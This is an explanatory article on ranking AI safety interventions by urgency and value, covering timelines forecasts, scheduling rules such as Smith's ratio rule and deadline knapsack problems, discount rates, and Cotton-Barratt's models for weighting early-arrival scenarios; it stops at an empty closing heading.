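# Prioritising AI Safety Interventions by Timing and Impact

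## Why the date of an intervention matters

There are more possible interventions (actions meant to make the development of advanced artificial intelligence go better) than there is money or staff to carry them out. Most writing on prioritisation, or choosing among these interventions, compares them by how much good each would do. Some interventions also have a deadline, such as the date when a regulator stops taking comments, a legislature adjourns, or a company ends an outside group's access to its models. Much research, by contrast, would be nearly as useful a year later. It can therefore make sense to delay the most valuable intervention if a less valuable one has to be done sooner.

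Suppose a team of four has funding for one year. A regulator will soon finalise a rule on outside audits of AI companies, and the team knows enough about audits to write comments that might improve it. The team could instead start a research programme on how to tell when an AI model is deceiving its users. They judge the programme to be worth more, say 3 units of good against 2 for the comments. But the programme could start next year, when the rule will be final and the comments worth close to nothing.

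### A ranking with no date in it

The usual method for ranking such options scores each by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the method a quantitative form for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on their careers:

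- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Calculus gives the same result. If I is the value of solving the whole problem, p(r) is the share of it that r units of resources would solve, and R is the resources now going in, then one more unit is worth I × p′(R). Counting resources as multiples of R splits p′(R) into tractability and neglectedness, which is 1/R. The more people already work on a problem, the smaller the proportional increase from adding one more.

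This product doesn't include a date. R measures current work, which may differ greatly from the total done by the time a solution is needed. The product also estimates the value of spending one more dollar rather than none, but the team has to decide whether to spend it this year or next. Commenting on a rule whose comment period closes on Friday can therefore get the same score as commenting on one that stays open for five years.

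This is mostly a result of the method's purpose, which is to compare whole problems, and a whole problem seldom disappears within a year. But timing matters even for whole problems. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change, whose effects are likely to be moderate in the near term and potentially large later on. If large harm did come within a decade, the likely cause would be an unforeseen feedback effect rather than the slow accumulation of warming, so different work would help. One can correct the scores by calculating them twice, once for a start this year and once for a start next year. The difference is the loss from delay, and the rule for ranking a closing opportunity against one that can wait is based on it.

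### Windows, lead times, timelines and returns

A *window* is the period in which people can still carry out an intervention with most of its effect. Some windows, such as a public comment period, close on a known date, but most windows in AI policy do not. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how requirements for independent audits of AI companies were taking shape in late 2026 through state laws, agreements with the White House and argument in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had just set out five things he thinks AI legislation must include. Anyone with a considered view on audits can probably still influence such requirements, but it is hard to say whether that will be true for four months or four years. A *closing probability* expresses this uncertainty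 as the chance that the window shuts within a stated period. If that chance stays at 40% a year, the window has a 36% chance of still being open after two years.

Windows for intervention can also depend on one organisation's goodwill. Anthropic has said it is giving six staff of METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Such access is at the company's discretion, as Mother Jones notes, so Anthropic could presumably end it without much warning.

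*Lead time* is the time between starting an intervention and its having an effect. It may be weeks for comments on a rule. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists founding a research field, writing a book, completing a PhD, advancing in government and training students as work that has an effect only after years. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

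Whether slow work helps in time depends on *timelines*. A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world as much as a new industrial revolution would. A single year is a poor substitute for the distribution. Earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published his timelines for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reads them as giving 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. If someone with those beliefs starts a six-year project in January 2027, it will end as the next presidential term ends, so there is a 63% chance that the AI comes first. The project could still be worth doing, since it may be very valuable in the other 37% of cases and some of the benefit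 may come before it ends. A plan based only on the most likely term would ignore both the 28% chance that the AI comes earlier and the 37% chance that it comes later.

The last of these ideas concerns how much one more unit of work adds. 80,000 Hours at one point renamed its tractability score "solvability" and redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling would remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Using one figure per doubling makes sense only if each doubling achieves about as much as the one before. This assumption is called *logarithmic returns*. Under it, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the answer.

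The arrival date of transformative AI affects the value of safety research through x, the total researcher-years spent on a problem by then. If each doubling of x solves 10% of a problem, and the field stays at 50 researchers, arrival in four years gives a total of 200 researcher-years, and one extra researcher-year solves about 0.07% of the problem. Arrival in twenty years gives a total of 1,000, and the extra year solves about 0.014%. The same work therefore does five times as much in the early case, but the early case may also be less likely. The logarithm is a convenient assumption for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. For some problems, research may achieve nothing until the solution is complete, and the 1/x rule would be badly wrong for those.

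### Three deadlines

People discussing urgency often fail to distinguish between when a particular opportunity closes, when transformative AI arrives, and when their own money or influence runs out. These dates can be decades apart.

An opportunity may close for reasons unrelated to AI progress. The regulator in the team's case will finalise its rule on schedule whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2060, so people who expect the later date have no extra time to comment. Short timelines also don't make everything urgent. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years can still put off a six-week study for a few months if it will be as useful then and somebody will be free to do it.

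The arrival of transformative AI can mean several different dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), separates the time until a system has some particular capability, until it has some effect on the physical world, until humans are out of the loop in AI research, and until a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Planners care most about the point of no return, but forecasters mostly publish dates for capabilities, which are easier to define. Anyone planning from a published forecast therefore has to guess how long after the capability the point of no return will come, then count back from that point by the lead time of the work. For planning purposes, Ord uses dramatic change to civilisation as his threshold, because plans that produce results after that are likely to be heavily disrupted.

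Money and influence can run out for reasons unrelated to AI progress, such as a grant ending or a sympathetic official leaving office, so it can be worse if transformative AI arrives late. Ord worries that if it has not arrived by 2035, people who spent years warning about it may look discredited and have lost much of their power, and the leading AI companies and the government in Washington may be quite different from today's. A group that stakes its credibility on everything happening in 2027 risks losing its influence sooner.

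### When transformative AI might arrive

Published forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades and use different thresholds. The earliest dates are in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) went from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year span, and Ord describes the community's current estimate as very broad. The site's definition of AGI includes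 a test of robotics but, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, requires neither long-horizon agency nor novel scientific insight. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The latest dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's April–May survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median year for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, is 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation,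 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The different thresholds do not explain most of this spread. Multiplying the survey's medians gives, very roughly, a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The AI Futures Project gives 35–65% before 2028 for a system that is, if anything, more capable. The survey's cost limit and its requirement that a panel agree push its dates back somewhat, and the AI Futures Project does not account for deliberate slowdowns. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about the pace of progress.

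Neither end of the range is a safe basis for planning. The biggest influence on the 2027 forecast was a report of 5 November in which METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. Lifland and colleagues warn that their modelling may contain errors. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

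There is also reason to think the late dates, 2047 and 2050, are too late. The survey closed about six months before the METR report, and its respondents belong to groups that have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This record is too short to show how many years too late the dates may be.

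Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A research group that tied a six-year programme to their latest median would have had reason to revise it twice in two years.

### Who has to choose

Funders decide how much to spend this year and how much to keep. Research groups decide which questions to take on, given that each will occupy scarce researchers for years. Advocates are the most tied to brief opportunities, since they have to act while a bill or consultation is open. Individuals choose jobs and training. Two people with the same AI timelines can have good reason to choose differently, because an engineer already inside an AI company can affect decisions next month, while a student starting a doctorate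 can't do so that soon.

Some argue that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them, because fewer people will have had time to prepare. Others would hold back money and commitments until they know more about what works. There is also a case for leaving some questions to later researchers, who will have far more AI help, provided the answers would still come in time. Some, including Ord, would spread work across short and long timelines because nobody yet knows which will prove right.

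## Ranking a closing opportunity against one that can wait

A team deciding between commenting on an audit rule and starting a research programme can often do both, one after the other. The simplest way to choose the order is to add up what each order would achieve.

Suppose a team completes one project a year. Project A is worth 60 units of good, and its window has a 70% chance of closing within the year. Project B is worth 100 and loses 5% of its value if the team starts it a year late.

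| Order | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 95 | 155 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 118 |

Doing A first is better by 37 units, even though B is the more valuable project. The same comparison works for any two projects of equal length. Write V for a project's value if it starts now and L for its loss from delay. Then:

- A first gives V<sub>A</sub> + (V<sub>B</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>)
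- B first gives V<sub>B</sub> + (V<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>A</sub>)

Both totals contain V<sub>A</sub> + V<sub>B</sub>, so a project's value affects the order only through how much of it a delay would destroy. A should go first whenever L<sub>A</sub> is larger than L<sub>B</sub>. Here L<sub>A</sub> is 42 and L<sub>B</sub> is 5.

If the closing probability is c, A's loss from delay is 60c, which exceeds 5 when c is above about 8%. The team therefore doesn't need a good estimate of c, since A would go first whether it was 20% or 90%. Misjudging how much B loses from delay is more dangerous. If B would lose 45% of its value in a year, it should go first even if A's window is 70% likely to close. Research that other people are waiting to build on might lose that much. The loss should count only what nobody else makes up, so it is much smaller for research that another group would do anyway.

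For the team with the audit rule, the comments would lose nearly all of their 2 units if they were delayed by a year. They should go first unless the research programme would lose about 2 of its 3 units from the same delay.

### When there may be no second year

All of this assumes the team will get to both projects. If it will do only one more, it should do B, because 100 is more than 60 and the team could not make up the difference later.

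Most teams are somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that the team can still do useful work next year. Doing A first is then worth 60 + 95q, and doing B first is worth 100 + 18q, so A first is better when q is above about 0.52. Doing A first gives up 40 units this year to gain 77 next year, which is a bad trade if the team probably won't be able to work next year. So if all work is likely to end soon, there is more reason to favour impact over urgency. This goes against a common reaction to short timelines, which is to rush to whatever has the closest deadline.

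Many things can lower q. A grant may not be renewed, key staff may leave, or transformative AI may arrive and make further work pointless. Some of these could also close A's window. Suppose that anything that ended the team's work would also close the window, and that the total chance of the window closing is still 70%. Then doing B first is worth 118 for any q of at least 0.3, and A should go first only if q is above 0.61. Treating the end of the team's work and the closing of the window as independent makes the urgent project look somewhat better than it is.

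A crowded second year can matter as much as an uncertain one. Suppose the team is sure of two years but also has a project D, worth 90, which loses 5% if delayed. Doing B and then D gives 185.5, while A and then B gives only 155. A should now be dropped, although it still has by far the largest loss from delay. With more good projects than years, A's real cost is the project it pushes out, and A would have to be worth more than 90.5 to earn a place. (If urgent tasks keep arriving, they can push out B as well.)

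Doctors face the same issue after a disaster. Triage protocols generally set each patient's priority by their injuries alone. *Priority Assignment in Emergency Response* instead models priorities that also depend on the number of patients and the available resources, to save as many people as possible.

### Projects of different lengths

Projects rarely all take a year. A long project delays everything behind it, so its length has to count against it. W. E. Smith published the standard solution in 1956 for jobs waiting for a single machine. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), an unfinished textbook, gives the rule and its proof. Each project has a duration p and a loss w for each month or year of delay. Doing the projects in order from the highest w/p to the lowest minimises the total loss from delay.

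The proof works by swapping neighbouring projects. Suppose project i comes just before project j. Swapping them delays i by p<sub>j</sub> months, which adds w<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub> to the total loss, and brings j forward by p<sub>i</sub> months, which subtracts w<sub>j</sub>p<sub>i</sub>. No other project moves, so the swap is an improvement exactly when w<sub>j</sub>/p<sub>j</sub> is greater than w<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>. Any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair like this, so a swap can always improve it.

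In the example, A loses 42 a year and B loses 5. If A takes a year, B should go first only if it takes less than 5/42 of a year, or about six weeks. Delaying A by six weeks loses as much as delaying B by a year. This assumes that A's loss is spread evenly over the year. If A's window is equally likely to close in each week that it is still open, more of the loss falls in the early weeks, and B should go first only if it takes less than about four weeks.

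Donald Reinertsen, a consultant on product development, made the idea popular among companies that design products and write software. O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay* gives his definition of cost of delay as the income lost if a project is a month late. Reinertsen calls the ratio rule "weighted shortest job first". Slides from Reinertsen & Associates (2018) illustrate it with three projects:

| Project | Duration | Cost of delay | Ratio |
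|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Taking the projects from the highest ratio to the lowest costs 7, because project 2 waits one period at a cost of 3 and project 3 waits four periods at a cost of 1 per period. The reverse order costs 160. The slides correctly describe this as a 96% reduction, but the figure is high partly because the projects were chosen so that the quickest is also the most expensive to delay, and partly because the totals count only the time before each project starts. Counting the time until each project is finished adds 29 to both totals and lowers the reduction to 81%.

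Scaled Agile's *Weighted Shortest Job First*, part of a widely used guide to managing software development, claims that getting the sequence right produces better results than ranking jobs by their individual return on investment. That is true only if all the jobs will eventually get done, which isn't the case with project D above. Software teams can usually come back to a postponed job because they have a stable organisation behind them, but a safety group on a one-year grant often can't.

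Some complications are easy to handle. Lenstra and Shmoys show that if all the projects are available from the start, interrupting one to work on another has no benefit. When several teams work in parallel, at least one optimal plan has each team following Smith's order, according to *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025), but the projects still have to be divided among the teams.

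The simple rule can misrank preparatory work. Suppose a three-month audit study has a cost of delay of 8 a month, but the group must first spend a month hiring an analyst. Hiring does no good by itself, so its ratio is zero and the rule would put it last, which would delay the study too. Treating the two as one four-month project, with a ratio of 2, solves this.

Bad estimates are harder to deal with, since research often takes longer than planned. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026) constructs cases in which every project has the same predicted ratio, so any order satisfies the rule, but some projects overrun. The result is bad when the overrunning projects go first, because all the others wait behind them. As a rough guide, if each duration could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, two projects' ratios must differ by more than a factor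 of four for their order to be certain, and many close rankings of safety projects would fall short of that.

### Fixed deadlines

Smith's rule assumes that each month of delay reduces an intervention's value by the same amount. But an intervention with a fixed deadline keeps its full value until the deadline and then loses all of it.

Looking only one year ahead can lead to a bad ranking. Suppose two public consultations both close at the end of next year. Each response takes the team a year and is worth 60. The team also has a research programme worth 100, which loses 10 for each year of delay. Either response can be delayed by one year without losing value, so a comparison of one-year losses puts the research first. The team then has time for only one response, and the total is 160. Answering both consultations first gives 60 + 60 + 80 = 200. The team has to compare whole schedules, because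 delaying both responses leaves only enough time for one.

In the standard version of the problem, each project has a value, a duration and a deadline, and is worth nothing if it finishes late. The team therefore has to choose which projects to finish on time, and can then do them in order of deadline.

Choosing them is the hard part. If all the deadlines fall on the same day, this is the *knapsack problem*, in which one has to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. Say a legislature adjourns in ten months:

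| Project | Months | Value | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| Y | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Z | 5 | 50 | 10 |

If the team starts with the project that has the best value per month, it chooses X. Neither Y nor Z fits in the four months left, so the total is 66, while Y and Z together give 100. The ratio rule fails because the team can't use those four months. If it could do part of a project for part of the value, X and four months of Y would give 106, and the rule would be right. A funder making many small grants can come close to doing this, but a small team with three large projects can't.

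The deadline problem is *NP-hard*. In practice, this means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer and stays fast for every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Jansen, Schumacher and Wambsganz (2026), in *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs*, note that the problem was on Richard Karp's 1972 list of 21 NP-hard problems. Among the exact methods they cite whose running time depends only on the number of jobs n, the fastest takes time that grows roughly as 2<sup>n/2</sup>.

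*Minimizing the Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs via (max,+)-Convolutions* (2022) points out that the problem is only *weakly* NP-hard, which means it is manageable when the numbers involved are small. Lawler and Moore's method from 1969 goes through the projects in order of deadline. For each possible amount of time used so far, it records the highest value that a feasible set of projects could achieve. It then considers adding the next project to each of those sets, if the project would finish on time. With 30 projects and deadlines up to 60 months away, this takes about 1,800 steps, whereas checking every combination would take more than a billion. The difficulty for AI safety planners is that they don't know the values and deadlines to put in.

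Some special cases are also easy to solve. If every project takes the same time, one can consider projects from most to least valuable and keep each one that still fits alongside those already chosen. If the aim is only to meet as many deadlines as possible, Moore and Hodgson's method adds projects in order of deadline and drops the longest one so far whenever a project would miss its deadline.

However, that second aim can be the wrong one. Eugene Lawler, in his chapter of Lenstra and Shmoys' book, describes two of its authors circling a foggy airport among planes that were running out of fuel. Minimising the number of crashed planes was easy, but minimising the number of dead passengers was NP-hard. The two were reassured that the controllers might solve the easier problem, since it gave their very small plane the same weight as a large one. An advocacy group that counts the consultations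 it has answered is also solving the easier problem, because the count ignores how much each consultation matters.

Uncertain or gradual deadlines are closer to most AI policy windows. Master, Chan and Bambos (2016), in *Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value*, study jobs whose value falls over time, mainly with disaster victims in mind. Finding the best order is intractable, so they test three simple rules for choosing the next job: the highest expected reward, the highest expected reward per unit of time, or the value that will reach zero soonest. In their simulations, choosing by reward per unit of time was the most reliable rule, especially with many jobs of very different kinds. Taking the nearest deadline first did as well in a few scenarios, but performed poorly when those scenarios changed slightly.

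For small teams, this is weaker evidence against favouring urgent projects than it seems, because none of the three rules compares what each job would lose by waiting. Ranking A and B by reward per unit of time, for example, would put B first and yield 118 instead of 155. Looking only at immediate reward probably does better when there are far more jobs than anyone can complete, since many will then expire whatever one does. The team with project D is in that situation, but a team with two projects and two years should compare what each project would lose by waiting.

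One solid result supports taking the nearest deadline first. *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System with Insights on Patient Triage* (Argon, Ziya and Righter, 2008) considers patients who may die before anyone treats them. According to Master and colleagues' summary, it shows that treating the most time-critical patient first is optimal if the patients with the shortest deadlines are also the quickest to treat. Short comments on a rule that will soon be final fit this condition, but a two-year research project meant to influence the same rule does not.

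### What goes into a discount rate

Closing windows affect some projects more than others, whereas a discount rate reduces all later benefits by the same percentage a year. Under a discount rate, if projects take equally long, the most valuable one loses the most from a delay, so ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by value. As a general rule for a continuous rate r, Lenstra and Shmoys order projects by w/(e<sup>rp</sup> − 1), where w is a project's value on completion and p is its duration. For small r, this is close to ordering by value divided by duration.

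A discount rate therefore cannot move a less valuable project ahead of a more valuable one of the same length and lead time. It matters when one project pays off sooner than another. How much it matters depends on the reason for discounting, and there are four common ones.

*Pure time preference* means counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this because they think the date of someone's suffering matters no more, morally, than its location. Frank Ramsey called the practice ethically indefensible in 1928. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that treating generations strictly equally would require people today to save an unreasonable share of their income, and that morality allows them to give themselves some extra weight. This dispute makes little difference when the payoffs are a few years apart, since a rate of 1% a year reduces the value of a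 benefit six years away by about 6%.

The second reason is the chance that a catastrophe comes first. Training a researcher achieves nothing if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends civilisation before the training is finished. This risk applies to all work, including AI safety, but at, say, 0.2% a year it lowers the expected value of the training by only about 1.2% over six years. This figure should exclude catastrophes caused by AI if the discount rate also includes the chance that transformative AI arrives, because they would otherwise be counted twice.

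For AI safety, the third reason, that transformative AI arrives before the work becomes useful, is usually much larger. *ai safety landscape and strategic gap*, a post on EA Forum, puts forecasts at a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within 5–10 years. A 25% chance in ten years is equivalent to about 3% a year, and a 75% chance in five years is equivalent to 24% a year. The post also argues that much current safety work is most useful if timelines are longer than 15 years. At 9% a year, the chance that transformative AI takes that long is only about 24%.

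Turning timelines into a single discount rate has two problems. First, some work keeps part of its value after AI arrives, and only the part that would be lost should be discounted. Second, the yearly chance of AI arriving changes over time. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reads it, implies about 15% a year in the next presidential term and about 10% a year in the term after that, if AI has not arrived by then. For a long project, it is better to use the whole distribution.

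The last reason is that invested money grows. At a real return of 5%, a funder who will need $1 million next year only has to set aside about $952,000 today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists the chance to grow resources before the critical period as one advantage of longer timelines. This is a reason to count later expenses for less, and it applies to funders with savings. It doesn't apply to a researcher's time, because nobody can save this year's working hours and have 5% more of them next year. (How fast a funder should spend its savings also depends on how quickly returns diminish.)

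For example, a six-year training programme might be worth 100 if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and a one-year project 60 on the same condition. Both use staff time rather than savings. If pure time preference is zero, and the yearly chance is 9% for AI arriving and 0.2% for another catastrophe, the programme's expected value is 100 × (0.91 × 0.998)<sup>6</sup>, or about 56.

| Yearly chance that transformative AI arrives | Six-year programme | One-year project |
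|---|---|---|
| 3% | 82 | 58 |
| 9% | 56 | 54 |
| 24% | 19 | 46 |

The programme is clearly better at 3%, the two are about equal at 9%, and the project is clearly better at 24%. Removing the 0.2% or adding 1% for pure time preference would barely change these numbers, so the ranking depends almost entirely on timelines.

A long lead time makes a project urgent to the extent that people know roughly when transformative AI will arrive. If they have very little idea, it mostly makes the project less valuable. When the chance of arrival is the same every year, a long lead time is no reason to start a project first. In the 9% row, delaying either option by a year loses about 9% of its remaining value, or about 5 units. But if transformative AI will definitely arrive in six and a half years, the programme has to start within six months or it loses all of its 100 units, while the one-year project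 can wait five years without losing any value.

The yearly chance of AI arriving also affects the choice between A and B, because it lowers q, the chance of a useful second year. Even if AI has a 24% chance of arriving each year, q is 0.76, well above the 0.52 needed to justify doing A first. But if the team also has a 30% chance of losing its funding, q falls to about 0.53, and the two orders are almost equally good.

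## The view that early-arrival scenarios deserve extra weight

The chance that transformative AI arrives soon counts against slow projects. It can also justify giving work designed for an early arrival more weight than the probability of that scenario alone would suggest. Many people can still prepare for an arrival in 2060, including some who are now at school, but only people working today can prepare for one in 2028. If few people have time to work on a problem, each of them may make a larger difference.

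Cotton-Barratt (2015), then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this argument into two small models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He wrote that almost everyone then thought a late arrival much more likely than an early one, and he asked whether that was enough reason to prepare mainly for the late one. He defined an early arrival as roughly human-level artificial general intelligence within 20 years (by 2035), and a late one as 20 to 70 years away (2035 to 2085). He left out arrivals after 2085 because work done in 2015 would matter less to them.

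### Problems of unknown difficulty

Both models assume logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt argued for this assumption in an earlier post, starting from a problem that yields nothing until it is completely solved. If nobody knows even roughly how much work the solution will take, each extra unit of work has some chance of completing it.

Suppose the solution could take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely. The chance that z researcher-years will be enough is then

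log(z/100) / log(1,000)

The chance of success rises from one in three with 1,000 researcher-years to two in three with 10,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, which follows from the 1/x rule.

The 1/x rule fails when people know something about how difficult the problem is. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that includes a long, predictable part. If the solution certainly needs 1,000 researcher-years and an early arrival leaves time for only 300, one more researcher-year adds nothing, although the rule would give it a very high value. Setting up an international inspection regime may be such a task, because much of the slow work is known in advance. The argument for favouring early scenarios is strongest for research problems that might turn out to be easy.

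### The value of direct work

Cotton-Barratt's first model covers the direct value of work. It uses three quantities for each scenario:

- p is the probability of the scenario.
- n is how useful a unit of present work is, compared with a unit done shortly before AI arrives.
- r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need the solution.

Present work is usually less useful than late work because people have to guess what the AI will be like. They have less to guess about if it arrives soon, so n should be higher for the early scenario. With logarithmic returns, one more unit of work is worth p × n / r. Writing S for soon and L for later, the value of early-scenario work relative to later-scenario work is

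v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Institute for their estimates. The last row of the table is for his second model.

| Ratio | Answers | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
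| Work done by 2015, later to soon | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so one more unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though the early scenario was between four and five times less likely. With the same medians for usefulness and total work, work on the early scenario is worth more as long as that scenario has more than about a 6% chance of happening, assuming one of the two does.

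Most of this advantage comes from the factor of 10. A later arrival leaves more years for research, and the world will probably be richer and more worried about AI by then. But the factor is easy to overstate. Suppose the later total is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years. The average is 5,500, but the expected value of one more researcher-year is the same as if the total were known to be about 1,800. Cotton-Barratt therefore points out that one should average 1/r, where r is the total, rather than r itself. The later total is presumably harder to predict than the early one, so comparing average totals makes early-scenario work look too good.

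### When work today attracts more work

The direct-work model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt found this assumption particularly questionable, so he built a second model that goes to the opposite extreme. In this growth model, the work on each scenario grows exponentially because of the work already done. If a group raises the total so far by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher when the solution is needed.

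With logarithmic returns, 1% more work is worth the same whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000. The arrival date therefore drops out. If h is the work done so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and the comparison becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median answer was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later scenario was worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one.

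The results differ because the models treat work on the later scenario differently. In the direct-work model, a unit of that work done now is a tiny part of a much larger total by the deadline. In the growth model, the unit grows along with the total, so the early scenario no longer gets the factor of 15 (1.5 × 10). It gets only a factor of 3, because it has received less work so far.

Real work is usually somewhere between the two. A paper might solve part of a problem and also persuade a reader to join the field. It doesn't take much recruitment to cancel the early scenario's advantage. If early-scenario work attracts nobody, a unit of later-scenario work is worth as much if it brings in 2.3 further units of equally useful work. A year spent supervising a student who then spends three years in the field could do that.

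Cotton-Barratt says the growth model favours the later scenario by assuming that growth never levels off. He concluded that preparation for an early arrival should aim at solutions, while preparation for a late arrival should mostly aim to attract attention and more work. The latter fits Ord's earlier argument that a late arrival strengthens the case for building up the field.

### How far to trust the estimates

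Only five people answered most of the questions. Eight gave probabilities, but they discussed them first, so their answers were not independent. All of them worked at the same institute.

They also disagreed a great deal. The direct-work model gives 0.12 if their lowest answers are combined and 153 if their highest are. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held either extreme set of views, but Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. The figure of 3.3 is therefore weak evidence that early-scenario work was better in 2015. The models are stronger evidence that a much less likely scenario can be worth about as much attention as a likely one.

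Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would neglect early scenarios by default. They might instead favour them, since people like problems that are close and concrete. But people also hate looking silly, and someone who gives an early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will appear to have wasted their time in most of the other 99% of cases. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger influence. That was a guess about 2015, when expecting AI soon was much less respectable than it is now.

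### What has changed since 2015

More than half of Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period has passed, and people now use "short timelines" and "long timelines" differently. Ord recounts that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30. Now "short" often means less than five years, and many people with long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Much of today's disagreement is therefore about dates that Cotton-Barratt would have called soon.

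Some forecasters now think the early scenario is more likely. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 gives a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033. Even if all of the remaining 37% fell before 2085, the ratio of early to late probability would be 1.7, equal to the highest of the eight answers in 2015. With that ratio, the growth model also favours the early scenario, by about five to one if the 2015 median for past work still holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are much closer to the 2015 median. Their medians imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance between then and 2100, so with a cut-off at 2035 the ratio would be below a third.

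Aiming work at an early arrival has probably also become easier. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the design on which those models are based. Anyone preparing in 2015 for an arrival in 2028 could not have known about either. People preparing for 2028 today can study systems that are probably similar to the ones that will matter. This advantage is much smaller for an arrival in 2035, since the technology could change as much again by then.

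The ratio of total work also has to be re-estimated for today's shorter timelines. Ignoring past work, a field of constant size will do four times as much work if AI arrives in twelve years as it will if AI arrives in three. If the field grows by 20% a year, it will do about eleven times as much. Fast growth strengthens the argument for early scenarios only if it would have happened without today's work. If today's work causes the growth, the growth model applies, and the larger total is no longer a reason to prefer the early scenario.

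### Whether most people should now focus on short timelines

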